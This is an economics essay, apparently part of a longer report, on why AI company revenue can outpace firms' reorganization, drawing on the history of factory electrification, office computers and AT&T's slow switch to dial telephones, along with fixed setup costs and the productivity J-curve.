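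More recent US data show job losses in a few kinds of work. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in June 2026 that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month on net in the industries it affects, Lichtenberg reports. That rate would eliminate about 132,000 jobs in a year, less than 0.1% of US employment. They see the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Layoffs that employers blamed on AI reached a record 38,579 in May and fell to 1,265 in October, but announced layoffs are a poor guide to AI's effect on employment because they leave out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled after workers leave.

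Researchers disagree about whether AI has already hurt young workers. *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (Rinehart, 2026) cites work led by economist Erik Brynjolfsson that finds an effect only among people in their early twenties in software and customer service. It also cites Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale, who examined the data behind the monthly employment reports and found "no strong evidence" of an effect so far.

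Bonney and colleagues find that firms that use AI in more functions and invest in changing their operations tend to have falling employment. Once the analysis accounts for this, employees' own use of AI tools is not associated with falling employment. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that job losses come when a firm builds AI into its operations. Few firms have gone far with that, which may explain why the effects are small. Evidence on output is also narrow. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes output per worker rising fast in a few AI-heavy US industries while their payrolls shrink.

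Firms expect larger effects soon, but they have overestimated them before. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said it had done so. This year, 39% expect a reduction. The executives in the four-country survey forecast modest changes even over three years, with productivity up 1.4% and employment down 0.7%.

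### How revenue grew faster than adoption

The combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 4.4-fold between the end of 2025 and October 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of US businesses using AI rose 1.4-fold, from 18% to 25%. If US businesses are typical of the two companies' customers, revenue per adopter about tripled.

Much of this comes from programming. A coding agent may work for hours on a single task, which costs the employer far more than an employee asking a chatbot a few questions a day. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people pays $30 a month for each of 300 chatbot users and $2,000 a month for each of 20 programmers who run coding agents. (The prices are invented.) The chatbots cost $108,000 a year and the agents $480,000. If the programmers double their use of agents, the firm's AI spending rises by 82% while its number of AI users stays the same.

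In McKinsey's survey, only about two in ten respondents said their organization was using coding agents at scale. The share was 31% at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue. Respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had constrained their use of coding agents.

A low adoption rate doesn't by itself prevent revenue from growing within months. The ChatGPT Enterprise records are weak evidence that other departments will come to use AI as heavily as programmers do, since most of the growth in tokens came from ChatGPT and not from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But revenue doesn't grow in proportion to tokens. OpenAI's total run-rate revenue only about doubled between August 2025 and March 2026, although that total includes revenue from consumers and other products.

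### AI spending and the world's wages

You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. The world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year and about half goes to workers, so world wages are very roughly $50 trillion. AI revenue is therefore about 0.4% of wages.

AI's share of the world's work could be higher than that, because AI usually costs less than the labor it replaces. If customers pay 20% of what the work would otherwise cost, $200 billion buys $1 trillion of work, or 2% of wages. If they pay 5%, it buys $4 trillion, or 8%. These estimates could be too high, because some of the revenue pays for things that nobody would have hired a person to do, such as answering a consumer's questions about a recipe. Total wages also include those of farmers, builders and nurses, so AI's share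 of office work must be higher than its share of all work.

AI revenue could rise tenfold and still be only 4% of total wages, so it has plenty of room to grow before wages become a limit. The ratio doesn't show how quickly revenue could grow, and the $50 trillion paid in wages is a poor estimate of maximum revenue. If AI did all the work that people are now paid for and AI companies collected 20% of its value, their revenue would be $10 trillion a year.

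## How long did electricity and computers take to change firms?

US factories began using electric motors in about 1883. Motors made up 5% of their power capacity in 1899, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929, and the large gain in productivity came only in the 1920s. Computers brought gains sooner, but the gains to large firms were still up to five times as large over five to seven years as over one. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, installed its first dial telephones when automatic switches had already existed for 30 years, and it took nearly 60 more years to finish replacing its manual switchboards.

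On this record, firms are unlikely to hand over most of their office work to AI within months. But the total length of these delays is a poor guide to AI revenue. Part of each delay was spent making the technology good or cheap enough, and the companies that sold it made many of their sales before their customers had finished reorganizing.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that was the wrong order for the product. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were running, and an engine breakdown could stop the whole factory.

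The first electric motors changed little of this. Most motors built before 1885 had less than one horsepower. When stronger ones came on the market, factory owners put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Printers and clothing makers valued the motors' cleanliness and steady speed, but their factory floors looked much the same as before.

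During the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft with its own motor, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. Managers could shut down one workshop without stopping the others. Group drive typically saved 20–25% of the coal, but fuel was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs.

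The larger gains came from unit drive, with a motor on every machine. Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, light the room properly and use cranes to move heavy parts. David and Wright add in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that unit drive made single-storey factories possible, with lighter walls and a faster flow of materials. In 1901, an engineering professor who had gathered manufacturers' reports found that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from firms that had chosen to electrify and were willing to share their results, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

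Manufacturers thus had some evidence of the benefit by 1901, but unit drive became the usual method only in the 1920s. One reason was that large factories could run more cheaply on steam than on electricity, and early utilities often couldn't supply enough current anyway. Steam turbines and larger networks made electricity cheaper in the 1910s, and the share of factories' motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines they had always built for belts. Several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their range by 1904, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

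David and Wright attribute most of the slow pace before the 1920s to the factories that firms already had. An old plant with a working steam engine still made money, and its owner would have had to write off the plant to get the full benefit of electricity. The investment boom of the 1920s gave many firms a reason to build new plants, which they could design around unit drive.

### Motor sales rose before productivity did

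Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives the total capacity of the engines and motors that drove factory machinery. The shares and growth rates below are calculated from those totals.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity | Motor capacity (million horsepower) | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 0.02 | – |
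| 1899 | 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 1909 | 25% | 4.6 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% | 15.6 | 13% |
| 1929 | 78% | 33.8 | 8% |
| 1939 | 86% | 44.8 | 3% |

David and Wright report that US manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labor and capital, grew less than 1% a year for about three decades, but more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most.

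Higher wages were another common cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages relative to prices were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. This gave employers a separate reason to reorganize just as unit drive was spreading, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Electric motors already provided more than half of factory power in 1919, when the productivity surge was only beginning, and many still turned shafts that drove groups of machines. Motor makers and utilities had therefore made a large share of their sales before most customers saw the main benefit. Economists usually cite electrification as an example of delayed productivity gains, but an AI company's revenue depends on purchases, which can come much earlier than those gains.

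Factories that already used electric motors still became much bigger customers for the sellers when they reorganized from group drive to unit drive. Unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity for the same machines, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load.

AI sales have already grown far faster than electric motor capacity ever did. Motor capacity grew by about 40% a year even between 1889 and 1899, when it started from almost nothing. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7-fold in 2025.

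### What firms had to add to their computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "We see the computers everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (as quoted in David (1990), *The Dynamo & the Computer*). David answered that electricity had gone through a similar period, when a wave of invention brought little productivity growth. The comparison suggested that Solow was looking too early. David and Wright cite estimates that computers and office machines provided around 1% of the services that US businesses got from all their equipment in 1979, and 13.8% in 1990. Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, and several studies attributed much of the increase to investment in information technology.

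Computers and electric motors are both general-purpose technologies, meaning they are used across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. David and Wright quote the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who argued in 1995 that such technologies open up opportunities but rarely provide complete solutions. A firm that buys computer chips, for example, has to add its own technical advances to them.

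Shops began using barcode scanners in the 1970s to save labor at the checkout and in managing stock. To get the full benefit, shops also needed inventory software, trained staff and suppliers who would print codes on their packaging, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). When the US tax agency introduced computers in the 1960s, it also had to create a new system of taxpayer identification and move work from its branches to central offices.

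*Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) provides the best evidence on timing. It studied 527 large US firms between 1987 and 1994, comparing growth in each firm's computer use with growth in its output and productivity over periods of different lengths. Computers contributed about as much as an ordinary investment of the same cost would over one year, but up to five times as much over five to seven years.

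Brynjolfsson and Hitt link the larger long-run gains to changes in how firms work. In *Beyond Computation* (2012), they conclude from case studies and company data that spending on organization strongly affects how much a firm gets from its computers. Another of their studies, summarized in AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, found that firms that combined computers with decentralized work practices were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers and kept their old practices could end up worse off than if they had bought none. (Economists later built this delay into a formal model, the productivity J-curve.)

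Measurement error may explain some of the difference between the one-year and seven-year results. Errors in measuring a firm's computer use obscure a small one-year change more than a large seven-year one, which makes the short-run effect look weaker than it is. Well-managed firms may also have bought more computers and grown faster for unrelated reasons. Still, a gap this wide fits the case studies, and it is the most useful historical estimate of how long office reorganization takes.

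If a computer earns a normal return in its first year, a firm has reason to buy it immediately, even when the larger gains take most of a decade.

### Why AT&T took so long to replace its operators

The telephone industry offers the closest precedent for AI labor, because a machine took over a specific job that people were doing inside an existing firm. Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, which later let callers dial a number without an operator. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service had spread to 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and its last manual exchange closed in 1978.

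Many common explanations for slow adoption don't fit AT&T. It had plenty of capital, manufactured its own equipment and had studied automatic switching for years. It also had a strong motive to automate, since operators made up more than half of its workforce in the 1920s and it struggled to hire enough of them.

For roughly the first 30 years, automatic switches weren't good enough. AT&T tested them in the early 1900s and found that they didn't really save money or provide better service than operators did. The switches needed another decade of development to match operators on speed and accuracy. In 1917, AT&T began advising its regional companies to install them in large cities.

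By then, AT&T had built almost everything else around its operators. The operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know the number. Dial service required new telephones, new directories, different maintenance staff and sometimes new buildings. Customers had to learn to dial, and some resented it. Callers in large cities were used to asking for an exchange by name and then giving four digits, so AT&T put letters on the dial. Regulators also had to approve any change in prices.

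Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why such connections can block automation. Each of the firm's activities, such as billing, combines a task of its own with a shared task, which at AT&T was switching. Automating either task saves α/2, and using the same method for both, whether human or machine, saves β:

**cost of an activity = 1 − α/2 × (number of its two tasks automated) − β (if both tasks use the same method)**

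Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. With people doing both tasks, the activity costs 0.85. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.90, because the machine doesn't fit the manual billing around it. Automating both lowers it to 0.65. A firm that tries the new switch by itself therefore loses money, although the complete change would cut its running costs by about a quarter. The complete change also needs an investment in every task, which pays off only if the machines are good enough and the market is large enough. (The numbers are invented, and Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate α or β for AT&T.)

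The size of the market explains most of the delay after 1919. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or about a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Manual switching became very expensive in large cities but remained manageable in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly converted to dial. The share was 79% for the next 50, 31% for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest. AT&T had a standard procedure for converting an exchange by then, but it left the small ones until last because they offered the smallest savings. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when its exchange was converted.

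It is less clear how much AT&T's monopoly contributed to the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991, under different regulations. But state postal organizations ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison can't show what competition would have done. A few small independent US companies installed Strowger's switches well before AT&T did, especially in rural areas where they could hardly provide manual service around the clock. AT&T considered the switches inferior to its operators, but they were useful to companies with no operator on duty at night.

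Automation also replaced fewer operators than the 70–80% that AT&T's engineers had predicted. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the switch to dial reduced their number by nearly 50%, because the company still needed people for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. Total telephone employment in those cities fell by about 30%, while the numbers of clerks, mechanics and managers grew. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross find that later generations of young women were just as likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work expanded. But ten years later, the operators who had held the jobs before the switch were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

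### How long technologies take to reach other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries, including technologies for transport, electricity, steelmaking and computing. On average, a country adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in these delays, and differences between countries account for 18%.

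Newer technologies have spread faster. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years. The average fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The recent figure is probably too low, because a technology invented in 2005 hasn't had time to show a lag of 50 years. But Comin and Hobijn found that lags shortened throughout the two centuries they studied, so the trend doesn't come only from recent data.

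Both studies measure the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a country. The adoption lag that matters for AI revenue runs from when AI can do a job to when firms use it for that job. The United States has already passed the first-use stage with AI, but heavy use can come much later. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. They also explain that an S-curve is a fairly good description of the share of potential users who have adopted a technology, but often fits badly once the measure includes how much each adopter uses it.

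### How far the precedents apply to AI

AI avoids some of the obstacles that delayed electricity. It reaches customers through computers and internet connections they already have, and they don't need to abandon a factory to use it. AI companies must still build data centers, but customers don't have to wait for one in their own town. British manufacturers give some idea of how much this could help. Parliament set up a national electricity board in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. British factories still took years to catch up with American ones, but by the end of the 1930s they were about as electrified. David and Wright think Britain caught up this quickly partly because it could copy methods that US firms had developed by trial and error.

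The delay from reorganization is harder to dismiss. Computers in the late 1980s didn't require new factory buildings either, but the firms that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied still gained much more from computers over five to seven years than over one. A takeoff lasting months would end before most firms had finished reorganizing.

But much of the historical delay came from products that were poor or expensive. For nearly a third of its 90-year history, Strowger's switch was worse than an operator or only as good. ETHW's *How They Won the Market* notes that early electric motors could hardly compete on energy costs in factories that already had steam engines. A takeoff would greatly shorten this part of the delay, because AI would improve in months by as much as earlier technologies did in decades. Measuring the delay from the date of invention therefore exaggerates how slowly firms respond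 to a product that already works.

Better AI might also reduce the need to reorganize. The telephone switch could do only one of the operator's tasks, so AT&T had to find other ways to handle billing, directories and confused callers. An AI system that could do the whole job, with the operator's telephone and paperwork, would have required few of those changes. AI researchers call such a system a drop-in remote worker. Firms will face much the same problem that AT&T did if AI does only some of the tasks in each job, but AT&T's experience will be a much weaker guide if AI companies can build drop-in remote workers.

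The famous cases are also a biased sample, because economists chose them for being slow. David wrote about electric motors to explain why computers had disappointed, and Feigenbaum and Gross set out to explain why automation takes so long. Feigenbaum and Gross also list technologies that spread quickly, including hybrid corn where it suited local conditions, and vaccines and antibiotics in the mid-twentieth century. Remote work also spread suddenly in 2020. Comin and Hobijn's sample is broader, but it includes only major technologies that succeeded, and it doesn't measure how quickly individual firms changed.

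The technologies that spread quickly fit into existing work. Farmers planted hybrid corn in the same fields, and antibiotics required no great change in how doctors worked. Feigenbaum and Gross expect automation to be easy when a task stands alone and hard when many other tasks depend on it. They say AI spread relatively quickly in fraud detection and more slowly in drug discovery. Coding agents seem closer to fraud detection, since they work on files and tools that programmers already use. That would help explain why so much of the growth in AI revenue has come from programming.

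David and Wright warn against using electrification to forecast how computers will spread. They think the history can show that it is too early to be disappointed, but can't show that a surge must come or when it would. The same caution applies to AI, where the history is more useful for checking whether an assumed pace of adoption is plausible than for forecasting.

At its fastest, electric motors' share of factory power grew by just under three percentage points a year, and dial service spread through AT&T's system at about the same rate in the 1920s. In the earlier hypothetical, a takeoff raised the work AI could do to $10 trillion a year, and the AI company started with $20 billion of revenue. If firms handed AI another three percentage points of that work each year at the same prices, they would move $150 billion of work in six months, and revenue would grow 2.5-fold to $50 billion.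 People would still be doing more than 97% of the work that AI could do.

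## What must a firm pay for and change before AI can replace workers?

A firm that wants AI to take over a job usually has to connect the AI to its own data and software, then change the jobs and rules around it. Much of the cost is the same whether the AI does one person's work or forty people's, so large firms can justify it for many more tasks than small ones can. The changes also take up staff time long before they bring any benefit, which can lower a firm's output for years. AI companies earn money during that period, but probably much less than they will once their customers have reorganized.

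### The cost of connecting AI to a firm

Suppose a wholesaler wants an AI agent to check suppliers' invoices, which clerks do now. The agent has to compare each invoice with an order and a delivery record. The orders may be in a twenty-year-old program that other software can't read, and the delivery records may be in drivers' emails. Someone must decide whether the agent may see suppliers' bank details or release payments. The purchasing and legal departments have to agree on a contract with the AI company. The clerks know which suppliers may bill early and which tend to charge twice, and they have to explain this while keeping up with their normal work.

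A cheaper AI model would barely reduce this cost. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 US factories to study AI use in 2021. Factories most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers, followed by a lack of expertise.

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi 2026), a study of 809 US financial institutions, found that return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) fell by 5.2 percentage points at smaller banks that adopted generative AI and by 1.3 points at larger ones. Large firms often have the most tangled software, and Kikuchi had expected adoption to hurt large banks more because they run many incompatible systems left over from decades of growth and mergers.

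The difference makes sense if much of the cost is fixed, but the amounts are hard to believe. US banks typically earn about 10–12% on equity, so AI would have had to consume over 40% of the smaller banks' profits. Kikuchi also counts a bank as an adopter if its financial filings mention generative AI, which is weak evidence of what the bank has installed.

### When a task is worth automating

A task is worth automating if the wages a firm saves over the system's life exceed everything the system costs:

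**years of use × (wages saved per year − running cost per year) > one-off cost**

The one-off cost covers the data connections, security work, contract and staff time. Suppose a clerk costs $60,000 a year, AI does the same work for $10,000 a year, and the system lasts three years. A small firm replaces one clerk and a large firm replaces forty. The large firm pays more to set the system up because it has more old software to connect. (All the numbers are invented.)

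| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved per year | $60,000 | $2.4 million |
| Running cost per year | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Net saving over three years | $150,000 | $6 million |
| One-off cost | $400,000 | $1.5 million |
| Gain or loss | −$250,000 | +$4.5 million |

The price of AI hardly matters to the small firm. Even free AI would save it only $180,000 over three years, less than half the cost of setting the system up. With the same one-off cost, a firm would have to replace at least three clerks to come out ahead. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* calls this point the minimum viable scale and illustrates it with a bakery. The bakery's five bakers each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so the task costs roughly $14,000 a year, far less than a camera system that could do it.

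In a takeoff, firms could have less time to use a setup before it becomes obsolete. If the large firm expected a much better system to make its $1.5 million setup obsolete within six months, it would do better to wait, because the setup would save only $1 million in that time. How often this happens depends on how much of the setup a firm can reuse. It should be able to keep most of its data connections and permissions when it changes models, but not its workarounds for the old model's weaknesses.

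The rule also leaves out the cost of checking the AI's output, which can add a lot to the running cost.

### An early measurement from computer vision

The Brookings article summarizes a 2024 study, led by MIT researchers, that applied this rule to computer vision, software that interprets images. The researchers reviewed official descriptions of US jobs and found 414 tasks that this software could take over, such as inspecting products for defects. They asked people who do these tasks how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building one that accurate, and compared it with the wages the system could save.

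Automation would have saved firms money on only 23% of this work, measured by what they paid for it. A firm with 5,000 employees could have profitably automated less than a tenth of its vision work, and even a firm with over a million would have had no reason to automate the last 15%. But if one vendor built each system and sold it to a whole industry at a competitive price, the share could reach 88%, because more customers would share the cost of building the same software.

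General AI models have moved the figures toward the 88% case. In the study, a general vision model needed further training for each new use. Current models can often do a new task from written instructions and a few examples, and their developers spread the cost of training over all customers. The 23% figure is therefore probably much too low today. The firm's own setup work doesn't become cheaper in the same way, and Brookings warns that data and staff will become the bottleneck if their cost falls more slowly than the cost of computing.

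That bottleneck could matter a great deal in a takeoff. The study found that costs must fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise linearly. For example, each tenfold fall in cost might add ten percentage points to that share. A takeoff could make the AI a hundred times cheaper within months, but if half of a project's cost is the firm's own setup work and doesn't get cheaper, the total cost can't fall by more than half.

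### Why one change at a time can make things worse

Connecting the AI is often only the first step. For example, a retailer might have staff investigate each refund request and a manager approve it. The retailer could buy an AI tool that investigates requests. It could redesign jobs so that staff handle only unusual cases. It could also change decision rights (who may decide what) so that refunds under $200 no longer need a manager's approval. The table gives invented figures for the value of the department's work after costs.

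| What the retailer changes | Value of the work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Only the AI tool | 95 |
| Only the job design | 85 |
| Only the decision rights | 97 |
| All three | 150 |

If the retailer adds only the tool, the AI finishes each investigation in minutes, but the cases pile up waiting for the manager and the retailer has another bill to pay. If it creates only the new jobs, too few people are left for ordinary requests. If it grants only the new decision rights, hurried staff approve refunds they should have refused. A manager who tried each change separately would reject all three and never find out that together they raise the value by half.

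Economists call changes like these complementary, because each is worth more when the others are in place. AT&T had the same problem when it automated its switching but not the billing around it. A failed AI pilot is therefore weak evidence about the AI itself, because the tool may have worked well in a department that still had its old jobs and approval rules.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, describe difficulties factories can face when they adopt AI. Some factories make goods to order, keep little stock and rely on workers to solve problems as they come up. AI that improves forecasts could disrupt these factories, and should better suit those that forecast demand and produce for stock. Speeding up one step can also make half-finished goods pile up at the next until the factory automates that step too. A factory that doesn't yet trust its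 AI may run the old production line alongside the new one.

### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning work takes up staff time that would otherwise go into products. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain why this can make a useful technology look like a failure at first. Their argument starts from growth accounting, the standard way to measure productivity:

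**output growth = capital's share × capital growth + labor's share × labor growth + productivity growth**

The shares are the fractions of income that go to capital and labor. Statisticians measure output, capital and labor, and define productivity growth as the part of output growth not explained by growth in capital and labor.

A firm's staff may spend time on complementary investment, such as redesigning processes, training colleagues and organizing data. Statisticians count those hours as an input but mostly don't count the new processes as output, so productivity appears to fall. When the new processes later help the firm produce more, statisticians credit the whole increase to productivity because they never counted the processes as capital. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

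Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It moves 10 of them to redesigning its processes for three years, after which they return to their old work and everyone produces 15% more. (The numbers are invented.)

| Year | Workers making goods | Measured output | Measured output per worker | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $10 million | $100,000 | $10 million |
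| 1–3 | 90 | $9 million | $90,000 | $10 million |
| 4 onward | 100 | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $11.5 million |

The last column values the redesign at its cost, $1 million a year in forgone goods. By that measure the firm was never less productive, though its sales fell. The firm recovers the $3 million of lost output by the end of year 5.

The redesign takes 30 worker-years. To finish it within a six-month takeoff, the firm would have to assign 60 of its 100 workers to it, and its output of goods would fall by 60% in the meantime. Even this estimate is optimistic, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that investment costs more per unit the faster a firm does it. Consultants could take on some of the work, but they don't know the firm and couldn't help every firm at once.

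For the whole economy, the measurement error depends on how fast the investment is growing:

**true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = h × i × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)**

Here h is the unmeasured investment that comes with each dollar of measured investment, and i is measured investment as a share of output. Suppose firms spend 2% of output on AI equipment and each dollar comes with $1.50 of unmeasured investment in reorganization. If investment grows 30% a year and the stock of equipment grows 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock grows 15%, the figures overstate it by 0.3 points. The error disappears when investment and the stock grow at the same rate.

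Nobody observes h directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets are worth, the difference may be the value of its unrecorded assets. For example, each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with about $1.90 to $3.00 of market value. In the version of the paper published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that including the hidden investments that accompanied computers and software makes US productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% higher than official figures showed.

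The method depends on share prices being about right. If investors were too optimistic about AI, it would mistake their optimism for useful reorganization.

### Losses at American factories

The original J-curve is about measurement, but McElheran and colleagues found that AI also caused real losses. They linked two Census Bureau surveys, covering 2017 and 2021, to records of manufacturers' performance, and combined the answers about AI into an index of use. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity. Factories that used more AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all signs of a disrupted production process.

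Their attempt to estimate the causal effect gives a much larger loss, about 44%. This estimate applies only to factories whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had enough AI expertise, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider it typical. It also relies on the strong assumption that such expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI.

Older factories had the largest losses, about half of which came from giving up management practices that had worked, such as regularly reviewing performance figures and getting workers to report problems. McElheran and colleagues cite an earlier study of a car plant where workers noted problems on whiteboards and engineers used the notes to improve the line. A factory that hands such decisions to an AI system may lose its workers' contributions.

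The early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger factories, each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell 1.5%. The comparison leaves out firms that closed in those years, which makes the later gains look better than they were.

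Before ChatGPT existed, these factories used AI for jobs such as inspecting products, guiding vehicles and forecasting sales. An office that adopts a coding agent doesn't have to rearrange a production line, so its losses may be smaller and end sooner.

### Profits at the largest US companies

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) followed 510 large US companies from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to score each company's AI adoption from 1 (none) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business), based on the passages about AI in its annual reports. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Two-thirds of these were technology companies.

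Companies in the early stages of AI adoption had net profit margins 1–3 percentage points lower than non-adopters, while companies with deeply embedded AI had margins about 6 points higher. The 6-point gap is very large relative to the average margin of 12%. The 1–3 point gap is small enough to be due to chance when all companies are taken together.

The J shape appears mainly outside the technology sector, where margins were 2–3 points lower in the early stages of adoption and 12.6 points higher with deep adoption. Technology companies had no clear dip. The 12.6-point figure comes from only 19 cases, and the dip outside technology is no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues compare companies only with others in the same sector and year.

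Revenue per employee did not rise at any stage of adoption, and was about 5% lower in the early stages. It should have risen if these companies had replaced many workers with AI, so their higher margins are unlikely to have come from replacing workers.

### Does AI raise profits, or do profits pay for AI?

Profitable companies can afford more AI, so high margins may come before deep adoption. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as correlations. They compare each company with its own past, which removes lasting differences such as a strong brand. They also run a test using the previous year's AI score. But neither method helps if a company becomes more profitable for some other reason and spends the extra money on AI.

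Another problem with the scores is that a company that already makes money from AI is more likely to get a 5. The score depends on whether its annual report describes AI as central to its strategy and financial performance. Some companies with a 5 sell equipment for AI data centers, including the chipmaker Broadcom and the network supplier Arista. Their profits reflect how much others spend on AI and don't measure what AI does for those buyers.

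The early dip could also occur because struggling firms turn to AI to cut costs. This seems unlikely in manufacturing, where McElheran and colleagues (2026) found that a factory's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. The early dip therefore has better support than the later gain, at least in factories.

### Reorganization is behind the pace of the 1990s

Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng used the computer era to estimate how long the dip might last, in a July research note described in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026). She compared US industries that invested more in computers and communications equipment with those that invested less. The investment slightly reduced productivity growth for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in the twelfth, at about 0.6 percentage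 points. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the arrival of the personal computer in 1981, the gains from AI would become clear around 2030.

Peng estimates that each dollar of computer hardware required at least $1.70 of complementary investment. About two-thirds went into software and databases and the rest into reorganizing the workforce, according to the Chinese news article *从创新到生产力爆发的“时滞”* (赵). Spending on reorganization did not rise sharply until the mid-1990s, more than a decade after the personal computer arrived. The industries that gained most were those that had invested most in redesigning work.

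Investment in AI hardware is growing faster than investment in computers did at the same stage, while spending on reorganization is growing more slowly. Peng measures reorganization by the share of pay that goes to employees involved in it, which may miss a lot, since a manager who spends an afternoon a week working out how to use AI still appears in the data as an ordinary manager. A survey by the Atlanta Fed suggests that US firms will spend about $280 billion on AI-related software, data and reorganization in 2026. Estimates from company data put the staff costs of the change at around $150 billion a year.

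It isn't clear whether $280 billion is a lot. Semafor reports that companies will probably spend $700 billion this year on data centers and other infrastructure, so the complementary spending would be 40 cents per dollar of infrastructure. But much of that infrastructure is used to train new models or serve consumers and foreign customers, so US firms don't need to reorganize around all of it.

AI could still pay off sooner than computers did. 赵 adds that the cost of using AI is falling much faster than the price of personal computers fell. A firm can also benefit from AI before its customers and suppliers have it, whereas much of the internet's value came only once most people were online.

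Employees may slow the change. Lichtenberg cites a survey in which 29% of office workers admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI plans. In another survey he cites, more than half had done work by hand at least once in the past month to avoid the company's AI tools. Companies that sell AI or help firms introduce it commissioned both surveys, so the numbers may be inflated.

### Does the dip slow AI revenue?

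So far, firms have kept increasing their AI spending despite the lack of visible returns. Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* reports an August 2026 Goldman Sachs analysis in which the median company's monthly AI spending per employee rose from $5 at the start of the year to $12 in July. Among the top tenth of spenders, it rose from $240 to $650. Only 2% of S&P 500 companies quantified AI's contribution to their earnings. Companies that reported measurable productivity gains did not grow their earnings significantly faster than their peers.

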